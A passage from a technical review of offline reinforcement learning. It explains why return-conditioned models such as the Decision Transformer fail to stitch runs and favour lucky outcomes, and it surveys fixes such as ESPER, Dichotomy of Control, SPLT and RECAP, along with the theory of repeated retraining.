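Relabelling removes the pessimism but leaves the optimism about luck. In the stitching example, the move from S to the junction gets a label of 1 instead of 0, so a target of 1 now selects it. In the card game, with accurate values, all 400 opening diamonds get a label of 1. The 200 winning hearts also keep their label of 1, because taking the maximum never lowers a lucky return. The model would therefore open with a diamond 400 times in 600, the same ⅔ that a correct forecast of its own play would give.

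Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with 100 random runs, after removing a run that came close to the best total reward. The Decision Transformer scored 15.9, CQL 40.0 and the relabelled version 42.2. They also used mazes in which the agent receives a reward only at the goal:

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | Relabelled | Relabelled with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
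| Small | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

The first relabelled version improved on the Decision Transformer in all three mazes but stayed well below CQL. One reason was that CQL discounts later rewards but the logged returns were undiscounted, so CQL's values were often too low to replace them. Discounting the returns as well closed at least most of the gap, though the researchers chose a different discount factor for the large maze and assumed they could tune such settings in the environment.

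On the standard robot logs, relabelling did not help. Averaged over six logs, the Decision Transformer scored 55.6, the relabelled version 53.6, and CQL 70.7. CQL's errors also affect the relabelled version. When the whole reward was moved to the last step, CQL overestimated the value of most states in one log of a walking robot, and relabelling lowered the score from 51.6 to 29.6.

### Forgetting the history

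Even after relabelling, a transformer that reads the history has a problem when it reaches the junction from S with a target of 1, because no logged run contains that combination. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) addresses this by letting the model drop part of its history while it is acting.

During training, the network also learns to estimate the highest return that followed a given history. It does this with expectile regression, which penalises estimates that are too low far more than those that are too high. When acting, the program tries different history lengths, keeps the one with the highest estimated return and predicts the action from that shortened history. At the junction, the estimate is 0 from the full history starting at S and 1 from the current state alone, so the program drops S from the history and takes the good action. The first move would still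 be a 50/50 choice, since nothing in the log connects S with success.

On six robot logs, the elastic version averaged 63.4, compared with 52.5 for the Decision Transformer and 66.7 for implicit Q-learning. Nearly all the improvement over the Decision Transformer came from two logs that mixed data from many stages of one policy's training. The score rose from 61.9 to 89.0 on the Hopper log and from 43.3 to 74.8 on the Walker log. One model trained on four robots at once totalled 276.4, compared with 235.1 for implicit Q-learning and 191.3 for the Decision Transformer.

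The variable history accounts for most of the gain. With two further logs included, the Decision Transformer scored 495.6 in total, the new model with a fixed history of 20 steps scored 507.6, and the full version scored 570.3. It is less clear whether all of this gain comes from stitching. Wu and colleagues found that the model shortened its history more often on logs from a single policy, where the scores barely rose. They suggest that on the mixed logs it also benefits from not being misled by poor runs. Because the program looks for the highest return that followed rather than the average, it could favour lucky outcomes in a random environment.

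### Joining runs in the training data

Ghugare and colleagues do the stitching in the training data, without estimating any values. Their method applies most directly to networks that receive a goal state instead of a target return. Each training example consists of a state, an action and a goal that the run later reached. The program searches for another run that passed close to that goal and replaces the goal with a state that the second run reached afterwards. In the junction example, the goal attached to a move from S changes from the junction to the reward.

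They tested this on new maze logs in which no single run connected the start with the goal. The change improved both a simple goal-conditioned network and the Decision Transformer on five of six tasks. Across their experiments, including some with images or target returns, it raised performance by up to 2.5 times. In one of the return-based tasks, the log came from two policies that each collected a different key, and the target return at test time was 2, which required collecting both keys. The method depends on a measure of distance between states, and it could create impossible examples if two nearby points lay on opposite sides of a wall.

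### Bringing values back into the policy

Later methods use value estimates more directly. *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a term to the transformer's training loss that favours actions with a high estimated value, calculated using a Bellman equation over several steps. The usual prediction loss keeps the policy close to the logged actions, while the new term pushes it towards better actions, even if the logged agents followed them with poor ones.

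*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) stays closer to supervised learning. It gives a goal-conditioned network an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal and maximises that probability without dynamic programming. It describes earlier methods of this type, including relabelling and elastic histories, as still limited in their stitching ability. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists two further approaches, generating intermediate states to aim for and training a hierarchy of models.

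*DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the target return with a compact description of the next stretch of the run, which the model predicts from recent history and uses to guide its action. The model learns these predictions from logged futures, so this step alone gives no reason to expect better play than the log contains. Training towards high reward comes afterwards, when the agent practises in the environment and a separate network estimates the value of its actions.

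### Can the network generalise its way to stitching?

All these failures follow if the model reproduces the logged distribution exactly. But a neural network also makes predictions for combinations it has never seen, so it might fill in the missing runs by itself. The Decision Transformer's shortest-path experiment supports this, since about a sixth of its paths were not part of any logged walk. Dynamic programming also depends on generalisation in most realistic tasks, because two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state. A network has to treat nearby states alike before value can pass from one run to another.

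Offline return conditioning has done poorly in direct tests. Yamagata and colleagues removed increasing proportions of the best runs from a Hopper log and compared each method with the best remaining run. CQL generally exceeded that run, but the Decision Transformer never did. Ghugare and colleagues found that giving the Decision Transformer ten times as much maze data hardly improved its success on unseen combinations of start and goal, and that adding layers had no effect. They also found that single runs in the D4RL maze data already contained most of the tested start-goal pairs, although researchers had used these mazes as evidence of stitching.

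The best evidence for generalisation comes from *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025). The researchers trained agents to move boxes to target positions on a grid. Some agents used Monte Carlo methods, which learn values from the outcomes of complete runs, and others used temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning, which learn from the estimated value of the next state.

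In one task, agents practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Q-learning solved this almost perfectly with one box, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, Q-learning also failed every time. Agents often moved a box diagonally too early and ended up in arrangements they had never seen.

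In another task, one of three boxes was already in place during training, but the agents had to move all three in the test. Most of the Monte Carlo methods lost little performance, and larger networks narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds of method. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size mattered more than the kind of method.

This result shows that stitching does not always need dynamic programming, but the finding transfers poorly to the Decision Transformer. The agents in the box task compared actions by their estimated values instead of imitating the actions that preceded a target return. They also collected 500 million steps of their own experience during training. As their behaviour improved, the later actions in their data improved too, whereas a fixed log still contains the mistakes of the agents that produced it.

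## Methods that separate the agent's choices from chance

Return conditioning selects for luck because it labels each logged action with the return, which depends on chance as well as on the agent. Most proposed fixes keep the supervised training but change the label, so that lucky and skilful runs no longer get the same label.

### Commanding an expected reward

Schmidhuber proposed such a repair in the 2019 paper that introduced upside-down reinforcement learning. The program keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action in each state. It then labels each logged segment with the sum of these averages instead of the rewards the agent received. In the gambling task, every large gamble gets a label of −5, every small gamble −2.5 and every safe play 1, regardless of its outcome. A command for 1 point then matches only the safe action.

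Averaging each step's reward is not enough if chance also affects the next state. In the delivery robot's log, setting out on the risky road always gives a reward of −1, and crossing a clear ford always gives 10. Averaging therefore leaves these rewards unchanged, and the lucky trip keeps its label of 9 even though the ford was clear by chance. For such cases, Schmidhuber proposes dynamic programming, which computes the value of earlier states by averaging over the states that could follow. Every trip on the risky road then gets a label of −1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 2, and the safe road keeps its 6. Schmidhuber acknowledges that this adopts central parts of traditional reinforcement learning.

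The same paper proposes giving the network the current time step as an extra input, a remedy that doesn't use averages. The network can then associate a lucky win at step 4,012 with that particular step, and Schmidhuber expects it not to be misled by "a few lucky past experiences". The idea is that outcomes that look random may come from a deterministic process, such as a pseudorandom number generator, whose rule the network could discover. If it can't, knowing the time step doesn't help it with the next gamble.

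### ESPER

Paster and colleagues start from a theorem about which goals a conditioned model can achieve. Let I be any property of a complete trajectory, such as its return or its final state, and let z be one value of that property. Suppose that at every step

p(next state | history, I = z) = p(next state | history)

where the history includes the latest action. Then a model that has learned the logged distribution exactly, and that sees the whole history, achieves z every time, provided some logged runs from the same start achieved it. The factors in a trajectory's probability show why. Conditioning on z leaves the environment's factors unchanged and alters only the policy's, which the model can reproduce. Its runs therefore have the same distribution as the logged runs in which I equalled z.

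The theorem also includes the converse, that a model can reliably achieve no other goals, but this is too strong. Suppose chance sends a robot to one of two junctions with equal probability. Every road from the first junction leads to the customer, but only one of the two roads from the second does, and in the logged data, the robot took that road half the time. If a delivery succeeded, the odds are two to one that the robot was at the first junction. Yet a model conditioned on delivery takes the correct road at the second junction, so it always delivers. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the method only needs it to be sufficient.

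The return violates the condition in the gambling task, because a payoff of 5 reveals that the large gamble succeeded. The agent's choice of action satisfies it. Once the history includes the action, being told again which action it was adds nothing. ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations, looks for properties of this kind automatically, in three phases:

1. **Clustering.** A neural network reads each logged run and assigns it to a cluster. A second network predicts the run's actions from the states and the cluster, and a third predicts each next state. The clustering network learns to make the action predictions better and the next-state predictions worse.
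2. **Averaging.** Another network learns the average return of the runs in each cluster. It does this from every step onwards, so the averages can take the place of returns-to-go.
3. **Conditioning.** An ordinary Decision Transformer trains on these averages instead of the logged returns.

The clustering network minimises

−β₁ × log p(action | state, cluster) + β₂ × log p(next state | history, action, cluster)

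where β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the two aims. The third network meanwhile trains to predict the next state as well as it can, so the two networks compete. Putting every run into one cluster would hide all information about chance, but it would also hide the differences in the agent's behaviour, and the first term penalises that.

In the delivery log, a good clustering would put all 500 risky trips together, with an average return of 2, and all 500 safe trips together, with an average return of 6. A target of 6 then selects the safe road. No cluster averages 9, so a developer who looked at the labels would not set 9 as the target.

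On the three stochastic tasks, where the highest possible average is 1, ESPER scored 1.0 on gambling, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048. It matched conservative Q-learning on gambling and beat it on the other two. The target also controlled performance, making the Connect Four agent reliably win or reliably lose and varying the 2048 agent's win rate from 30 to 80 per cent. ESPER's cluster averages on 2048 matched the skill levels of the players who produced the log. This suggests a ceiling on performance, since a cluster's average describes play already in the log.

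Paster and colleagues also trained several versions with different settings on the gambling task. Those whose clusters helped predict the next state performed worse, as expected from the theorem.

In a deterministic environment, the next state is already predictable, so the adversarial term has nothing to remove. Each run can then have its own cluster, whose average return is simply that run's return, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. In tests on the nine standard combinations of simulated robot and log, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer averaged 62.7.

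The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment's transitions, because a network that can't predict the next state can't detect when the clusters contain information about chance. Adversarial training is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The team tuned the number of clusters and the balance between the two terms separately for each environment.

### Dichotomy of Control

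Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, build the separation into the training objective. (The name refers to the Stoic distinction between what a person can and cannot control.) An encoder network compresses the future of a logged run into a code z, and the policy learns to predict each action from the history and this code. The code may contain information about the agent's later actions, but two constraints exclude information about chance:

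MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0  and  MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another, and it is zero only when knowing one doesn't help at all. The constraints therefore require that z not improve a prediction of the reward or the next state that already uses the history, the state and the action.

In practice, the program turns the constraints into a penalty. A separate network is trained to use the code to distinguish the reward and next state that actually occurred from others drawn at random from the log. The better it does this, the larger the penalty.

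The code z has no natural "high" value to ask for, so the method trains two networks to choose a code. One generates codes that are plausible from the starting state, and the other, V(z), predicts the return that goes with each code. Before acting, the program generates many codes and picks the one with the highest V(z), so the developer no longer has to set a target return.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a choice between a risky action that earns 100 points 1 per cent of the time and a safe action that always earns 10. A Decision Transformer with a target of 100 takes the risky action and averages 1 point. Under the constraints, a code can record that the agent took the risky action but not that it earned the 100 points. That code's value is therefore about 1, and the program selects the code for the safe action.

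V(z) provably equals the average return the policy achieves when it acts on the code z, provided that the constraints hold exactly, the networks fit perfectly and the log reflects the real environment. With finite data, choosing the highest of many estimates tends to favour one that is too high, as in offline Q-learning. The risk is smaller here because every candidate code describes behaviour in the log.

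The first experiment used the task in which no target return works because the logged agent rarely takes the better of two actions. After training on 1,000 logged choices, the return-conditioned policy chose each action half the time, as the formula predicts, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best achievable average return in every version tested.

In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid and sometimes slides sideways instead of moving in the direction it chose. The logs held 100 runs by an agent that had averaged 0.7 in the original game, with some of its actions replaced by random ones:

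| Share of random actions in the log | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% | Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer performed similarly |
| 50% | Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness |
| 70% | The Decision Transformer barely improved on behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably |

Dichotomy of Control also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with random noise added to their actions, and its gains were larger on robots that are harder to control, such as the humanoid.

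One of Yang and colleagues' three criticisms of ESPER is that it ignores chance in the rewards, since its adversarial term concerns only the next state. This matters less than it seems, because the clustering network in the published pseudocode receives only states and actions. A lucky reward can influence the clusters only if it shows up in a later state, and the adversarial term covers that case.

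Another criticism is that a target return cannot distinguish two very different behaviours with the same average return. For example, if one cluster of runs passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a network that outputs a single steering angle might average the two and hit the obstacle. Conditioning on a code avoids this because each behaviour can have its own code.

An early draft of the ESPER paper wrongly claimed that its guarantee held for policies that see only the current state. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample with two successive choices, each 0 or 1. Suppose a cluster contains the runs 00 and 11. A policy without memory learns to pick 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, so half its runs are 01 or 10, which are not in the cluster. Paster and colleagues have since corrected the theorem to require a policy that sees the history, though they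 report that policies without memory work well in practice. The guarantee for V(z) holds even without memory if rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. In that case, the mismatched runs change which choices occur together but not how often each choice occurs, so the average return stays the same.

### Separate models and a worst-case search

The Trajectory Transformer's search treats the environment's response as if the agent could choose it. Villaflor and colleagues fix this in their SPLT (Separated Latent Trajectory) Transformer by training separate models of the agent's policy and the world. Each model takes a short code as input. In driving, a policy code might stand for following closely or keeping a distance, and a world code for whether the car ahead brakes or speeds up.

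Each code consists of at most four binary choices, so there are at most 16 policy codes and 16 world codes. The program generates a predicted trajectory for each of the 256 pairs by alternating between the two models. Both codes stay fixed for the whole prediction, so looking further ahead does not multiply the number of candidates. Writing R(i, j) for the predicted return of policy code i under world code j, the program selects

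max over i of min over j of R(i, j)

The search carries out the first step of the selected trajectory and then plans again. In the five-state example, the worst outcome is −10 for the first action and 4 for the second, so the search correctly takes the second.

In the toy driving task, SPLT averaged 78.5 without a crash, almost as much as the best logged controller and about 5 points more than a Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target. The advantage was smaller in the CARLA simulator:

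| Method | Successful trips in an unseen town | Driving score on harder routes |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 95.3% | 51.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 55.7 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 99.0% | 66.5 |

SPLT clearly improved on the Trajectory Transformer in both tests. Implicit Q-learning, which uses dynamic programming, did better than SPLT in the unseen town, and the difference between their scores on the harder routes was within the variation between training runs. SPLT's main practical advantage over the Decision Transformer is that it doesn't need a tuned target return.

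A worst-case search can make very different choices from one that maximises the expected return. If the delivery robot's ford flooded on only one day in 1,000, the risky road would give an average return of about 8.99. SPLT would still choose the safe road, for a return of 6, as long as one of its world codes represented the flood. If none did, it would treat a clear ford as certain. How SPLT handles rare dangers therefore depends on which outcomes training happens to assign to a code. Villaflor and colleagues accept the caution because they have safety-critical tasks such as driving in mind.

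Yang and colleagues object that SPLT's codes may still contain information about chance. Training penalises the total amount of information in a code without distinguishing actions from chance. A strong penalty prevents the codes from representing different behaviours, while a weak one lets them include information about chance. SPLT's penalty is very weak, so a policy code might mean "accelerate as drivers did when the road cleared". But the planner tests each policy code against all the world codes, including those in which the car ahead brakes, so it can reject that code if it predicts a crash.

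### Opponents as well as chance

Taking the minimum makes more sense when an opponent wants the agent to lose. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* replaces each logged return with an estimated minimax return, which is what the agent would get from that point if it played as well as possible and the opponent played to minimize that return. The estimate uses only moves in the log. If an opponent decides the outcome in the gambling task, the labels become −15 for the large gamble, −6 for the small one and 1 for the safe action, so a logged win against a careless opponent no longer counts as evidence for gambling.

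In games such as backgammon, the agent faces both an opponent and dice, and using the minimum return would be too pessimistic because it assumes the worst rolls. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* treats each step as a small game between the two players, with payoffs averaged over the random next states. The transformer then conditions on that game's equilibrium value. This calculation treats the agent's moves, the opponent's moves and chance differently, whereas a logged return combines all three in one number.

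### Advantage labels and robots that learn from experience

A *critic* is a value function that a program learns alongside a policy to judge the policy's actions. Kumar and colleagues (2019) used such estimates and found that conditioning on advantages worked much better than conditioning on returns. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious use of the idea so far, a robot system called RECAP from the company Physical Intelligence. RECAP trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements of the robot's arms.

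In every task, the robot loses 1 point per step until the episode ends and receives a large penalty if it fails. The value of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps still needed, and much lower where failure is likely. A value network learns to predict this value from the returns of logged episodes, without dynamic programming. Amin and colleagues say that a value function for actions, learned from all the data as in Q-learning, would be better in principle, but they found their version simple and highly reliable.

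The program then labels every logged action in the model's input, with the text "Advantage: positive" if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Actions that a human operator took to correct the robot always get the positive label, on the assumption that experts correct well. The model learns from all the data, good and bad, and normally receives the positive label when it acts.

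In theory, an advantage is an average over everything that might happen after an action. RECAP estimates it from what happened once. During training on a particular task, the estimate is

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(situation after 50 steps) − V(situation now)

Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value network predicts 3,000 more steps. Fifty steps later, the network predicts 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. The reward for each step is −1 whatever the robot does, unless the episode ends, so the label depends almost entirely on the situation the robot reaches.

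This removes any luck that comes more than 50 steps later, because the value network averages over it, but luck within the 50 steps stays in the label. For example, if the shirt happened to fall flat, the robot's last movements look better than they were. In the earlier, general training phase, the program uses the rewards of the entire episode, so all of the episode's luck remains.

The delivery log shows how much this can matter, even with a lookahead of a single step. The depot has a value of 4 under the logged policy. The estimated advantages are:

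- Safe road: −2 + 8 − 4 = +2
- Risky road, clear ford: −1 + 10 − 4 = +5
- Risky road, flooded ford: −1 − 4 − 4 = −9

With a threshold of 0, the positive examples are 500 safe trips and 250 lucky ones. The conditioned robot takes the risky road a third of the time and averages 4.67, which is better than the log's average of 4 but below the safe road's 6. With a threshold of 3, only lucky trips count as positive, so the robot always takes the risky road and averages 2. The risky road's true advantage is −2, and if the labels had been based on true advantage, the robot would have taken the safe road every time.

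RECAP sets its threshold so that a chosen share of the data passes, usually about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the team wanted more speed, the share was about 10 per cent. In the delivery log, a 10 per cent cut-off would admit only lucky trips. Folding laundry presumably involves much less luck of this kind, and the stricter cut-off did no visible harm there.

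Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso with a professional machine and assembling cardboard boxes. They compared the final model with an earlier version trained only on human demonstrations. On espresso and a varied set of laundry, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt so that the collar faced up, starting from a position that often made the earlier version fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

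These gains combine the effects of new data, human corrections on some tasks and the advantage labels. A comparison on the T-shirts and shorts isolates the effect of the labels better, because RECAP and two alternative methods were trained on the same robot data. Both alternatives also used a value function. One gave more weight to high-advantage actions, and the other was a version of PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. RECAP completed far more folds per hour than either. None of these comparisons tested advantage labels against plain success labels, so they do not show how much partly removing luck contributed.

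Related work in 2026 has mostly addressed other problems. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains robots to recover from mistakes such as a dropped object. It gives each moment of a logged run a number between 0 and 1. Successful runs and successful recoveries get 1, and the mistakes that made a recovery necessary get 0. A failed run gets a score based on its similarity to successful ones, multiplied by (1 − t/T)³, where t is the current step and T is the length of the run. Halfway through the run, this factor is 0.125. When the robot acts, it always receives 1.

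In tests where the researchers deliberately disturbed the task, average success rose from 20 to 75 per cent. However, the labels record what happened in each run rather than what would happen on average. Every step of a lucky success is labelled 1, so on tasks where risky actions can succeed by chance, the method would have the same weakness as ordinary success conditioning. Liufu and colleagues did not compare the method directly with RECAP.

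*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) groups human demonstrations into six clusters by video similarity and conditions a robot's policy on the cluster. A second network learns from the robot's own attempts which cluster to choose in a given situation. The clustering does not exclude chance, so a cluster could consist partly of lucky runs. But the choice of cluster depends on the rewards the robot gets when it tries to reproduce a cluster's behaviour, and behaviour that only worked by luck will often fail. On folding clothes, the method succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 18 of 20 for the system it builds on.

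### Which repairs estimate an expected value

A label is free of luck if lucky and unlucky runs that followed the same choice get the same score. The delivery log makes it possible to compare the methods on this point, assuming that each learns perfectly:

| Label | Risky road, clear | Risky road, flooded | Safe road | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged return | 9 | −5 | 6 | Risky road if the target is 9 |
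| Schmidhuber, average reward per step | 9 | −5 | 6 | Risky road if the target is 9 |
| Schmidhuber, dynamic programming | 2 | 2 | 6 | Safe road |
| ESPER, average of the cluster | 2 | 2 | 6 | Safe road |
| Dichotomy of Control, value of the code | 2 | 2 | 6 | Safe road |
| SPLT, worst case | −5 | −5 | 6 | Safe road |
| RECAP, one-step lookahead | +5 | −9 | +2 | Risky road a third of the time if the threshold is 0 |
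| RePO-VLA, progress | 1 | below 1 | 1 | Risky road a third of the time |

Of the four labels that lead to the safe road every time, three are estimates of expected return. The fourth, SPLT's, takes the minimum over possible outcomes instead of the average. RECAP's labels still contain some luck because it estimates an expected value for the situation at the end of its lookahead but not for the action itself. These repairs therefore reintroduce the value function, which return conditioning had seemed to make unnecessary.

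ESPER, Dichotomy of Control and RECAP fit their values to the returns that logged runs achieved. This is ordinary supervised learning, so separating choices from chance doesn't necessarily bring back dynamic programming. These methods never estimate the value of an untried action, so they avoid the worst overestimates of offline Q-learning. But their values reflect how the logged agents went on to act, which may be worse than how the new policy would act.

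How much this matters depends on whether the average covers one choice or a whole sequence. In the three-card game, opening with the heart has the better average result, because most logged players who opened with a diamond made a mistake later. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control can label the whole sequence of choices, so that the games with three diamonds form their own group, with an average of 1. A model that aims for that group wins every time. This only works if some logged player made all the right choices in one run. Neither method can stitch together good choices from different runs, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge for Dichotomy of Control.

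For large robot models, conditioning has practical advantages over choosing the action with the highest estimated value. Each movement is a long series of continuous numbers, so there is no short list of actions to compare. RECAP's model also generates movements in a way that makes their probabilities hard to calculate, and many standard algorithms need those probabilities. Conditioning only requires adding an input to a model that already learns by imitation, and the resulting movements stay close to ones that people or earlier versions of the robot have carried out.

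## What happens when the model is retrained on its own behaviour

If a conditioned model acts in the environment and the developer retrains it on the new runs, again conditioning on return, the data can improve along with the behaviour. This loop leads to the best policy in some circumstances, but in slightly different ones it stops improving before reaching it, or makes a good policy worse.

### How the odds change from round to round

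In the three-card game, one round of conditioning on wins lowers the probability of opening with a diamond from ½ to ⅓. In 300 of the conditioned model's games, about 100 open with a diamond and all of them win, while 200 open with a heart and about 100 of those win. Half of the new wins therefore began with a diamond, and a second round of conditioning raises the probability of that opening to ½. From then on, the odds of a diamond double every round:

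| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of opening with a diamond | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | ½ | ⅜ |
| 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| 2 | ½ | ¾ |
| 3 | ⅔ | ⅚ |
| 4 | ⅘ | 9/10 |

The odds double because a diamond now wins twice as often as a heart. For a task with a single choice, Douglas and colleagues show that the policy after k rounds is

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) × p(success | a)^k

so each round multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their success rates.

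Retraining produces a good policy in the task where the two actions succeed 90 and 10 per cent of the time, even though no target return gave one before retraining. The agent takes the better action 50 per cent of the time after one round, 90 per cent after two and 98.8 per cent after three. Its average return rises from 0.5 to 0.82 and then 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.9.

Progress is much slower if the actions have nearly equal success rates. In Russo's example with rates of 0.505 and 0.495, the odds of the better action grow by about 2 per cent a round. Starting from even odds, the policy needs about 110 rounds to take the better action 90 per cent of the time and about 230 to take it 99 per cent.

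### When the loop reaches the best policy

In a task with several steps, an early action's success rate changes between rounds because the later play changes. Douglas and colleagues therefore argue backwards from the last step. Once the later choices have settled, each earlier action has a fixed success rate, and the argument about odds applies to it. Dynamic programming also works backwards, using estimated values. The retraining loop relies instead on the agent's improved later play, which changes how often each early action leads to success.

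Their theorem is that repeated conditioning converges to an optimal policy, and that predictor-policy incoherence shrinks to zero. It assumes a finite number of states, actions and steps, and a single yes-or-no reward at the end. The starting policy must give every action some probability in every state, and each round must condition exactly, which takes unlimited data. The environment may be random. (The written proof describes the limit in terms of the best fixed sequences of actions, which is too narrow if the best later action depends on a chance event. The conclusion survives, because the backward argument can treat each later state separately.)

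Brun and Sun prove that, for a broad class of tasks, the loop converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the starting policy sometimes took. For tasks with discounted rewards, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of that policy grows no faster than 1/ε^p, where p depends on the task. They credit an earlier analysis with showing that the update is equivalent to that of reward-weighted regression, an older method that imitates every run but gives more weight to those with higher returns. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already proved that this method converges to an optimal policy if no neural network has to approximate the policy.

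With limited data, repeated retraining can permanently eliminate a good action. Suppose the developer in Russo's two-action example collects only 100 runs per round, and the new policy copies the proportions of the two actions among the roughly 50 successes. Sampling noise then typically shifts those proportions by about 7 percentage points a round, while the better action's advantage shifts them by only half a point. The usual approximation from genetics for two competing genes in a small population gives about a 27 per cent chance that the policy ends up always taking the worse action. Further rounds cannot correct this, because the better action no longer appears in the data. Russo raises the same concern, noting that success conditioning never forces the agent to explore.

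### A padlock and noughts and crosses

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining with small transformers on two games. In the first, a padlock with 15 switches opens when the switches match a secret code. Ten digits of the code were always the same and five varied from game to game. The training data came from experts who knew the whole code, so in the data the lock always opened after they had set the last five switches.

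A model trained on these runs has no way to determine the last five digits. It flips some of the switches anyway, then predicts that the lock will open, as it would if an expert had flipped them. Researchers call this an *auto-suggestive delusion*, because the model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact. Douglas and colleagues measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. The result was 1.39, which is the divergence when a model is certain of something that happens a quarter of the time.

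They then let the model play, labelled its failed attempts as failures and trained it on the results, which reduced the error to 0.18. In principle, a single exact retraining removes a delusion of this kind, because the model's flips carry no information about the code and the new data show this. But the model's accuracy at opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained only on random play scored 0.05 per cent, so nearly all of the skill came from imitating the experts, and retraining mainly corrected the forecast.

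Retraining improved play more clearly in the second game, noughts and crosses. The first model learned from all 255,168 possible games. Conditioned on winning, it played 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random, and Douglas and colleagues trained it further on those games. They did this twice. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

| | Conditioned on winning, moving first | Conditioned on winning, moving second | Unconditioned, moving first |
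|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

After one round, the unconditioned model scored about as well as the conditioned model that had produced its new training games. This is how the loop is supposed to work, with training making the last round's best play typical and conditioning then improving on it. The second round added little, though, and a perfect player who moves first beats a random opponent almost every time.

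The gap between the conditioned and unconditioned policies didn't shrink steadily either. For the player who moved first, the divergence was 4.48 at the start, 4.05 after one round of retraining and 4.63 after two. Two rounds can't refute the theorem, which requires the divergence to vanish only in the limit, but they don't show the model becoming more coherent.

### A loop that makes a perfect policy worse

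Upside-down reinforcement learning also retrains on the agent's own runs. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) describes a very simple task where the method never reaches the best policy. The team included Schmidhuber and Srivastava, who had developed the method. In the title, "episodic resets" means the agent starts afresh after each run, and "diverge" means the policy settles somewhere other than the optimum.

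In the task, the agent receives a command to reach either state 0 or state 1, with equal probability, and takes one action. Action 0 leads to state 0 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to state 1. Action 1 does the reverse. The best policy always takes the action that matches the command, and it succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

Suppose the agent already follows this policy and collects 1,000 runs. It takes action 0 in 500 of them and reaches state 0 in 300. It takes action 1 in the other 500 and ends up in state 0 by accident in 200. Upside-down reinforcement learning relabels every run with the state it reached, whatever the command was. It therefore has 500 examples of reaching state 0, of which only 300 used action 0. The retrained agent takes the matching action 60 per cent of the time, and its success rate falls from 0.6 to

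0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Further rounds change nothing. The agent still takes each action half the time overall, so the relabelled data contain the same proportions as before.

Douglas and colleagues also allow chance in the environment, and both analyses assume exact learning from unlimited data. The analyses differ in how they treat a run that misses its goal. The theorem has one goal, and conditioning discards the runs that missed it. In the counterexample, one model serves two goals, so a run that missed one becomes an example of how to reach the other. Training on these accidental successes pulls the policy for each command towards the wrong action.

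The difference is easy to see if both procedures start from random choices in the same task:

| Round | Matching action, all runs relabelled | Matching action, only runs that met their own command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that the procedure in the last column is reward-weighted regression, so it converges to the optimum. But it discards about half of the data in this task, and far more when the agent rarely carries out its commands. Relabelling, by contrast, uses every run, which is one of the method's main attractions.

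### How much a little randomness costs

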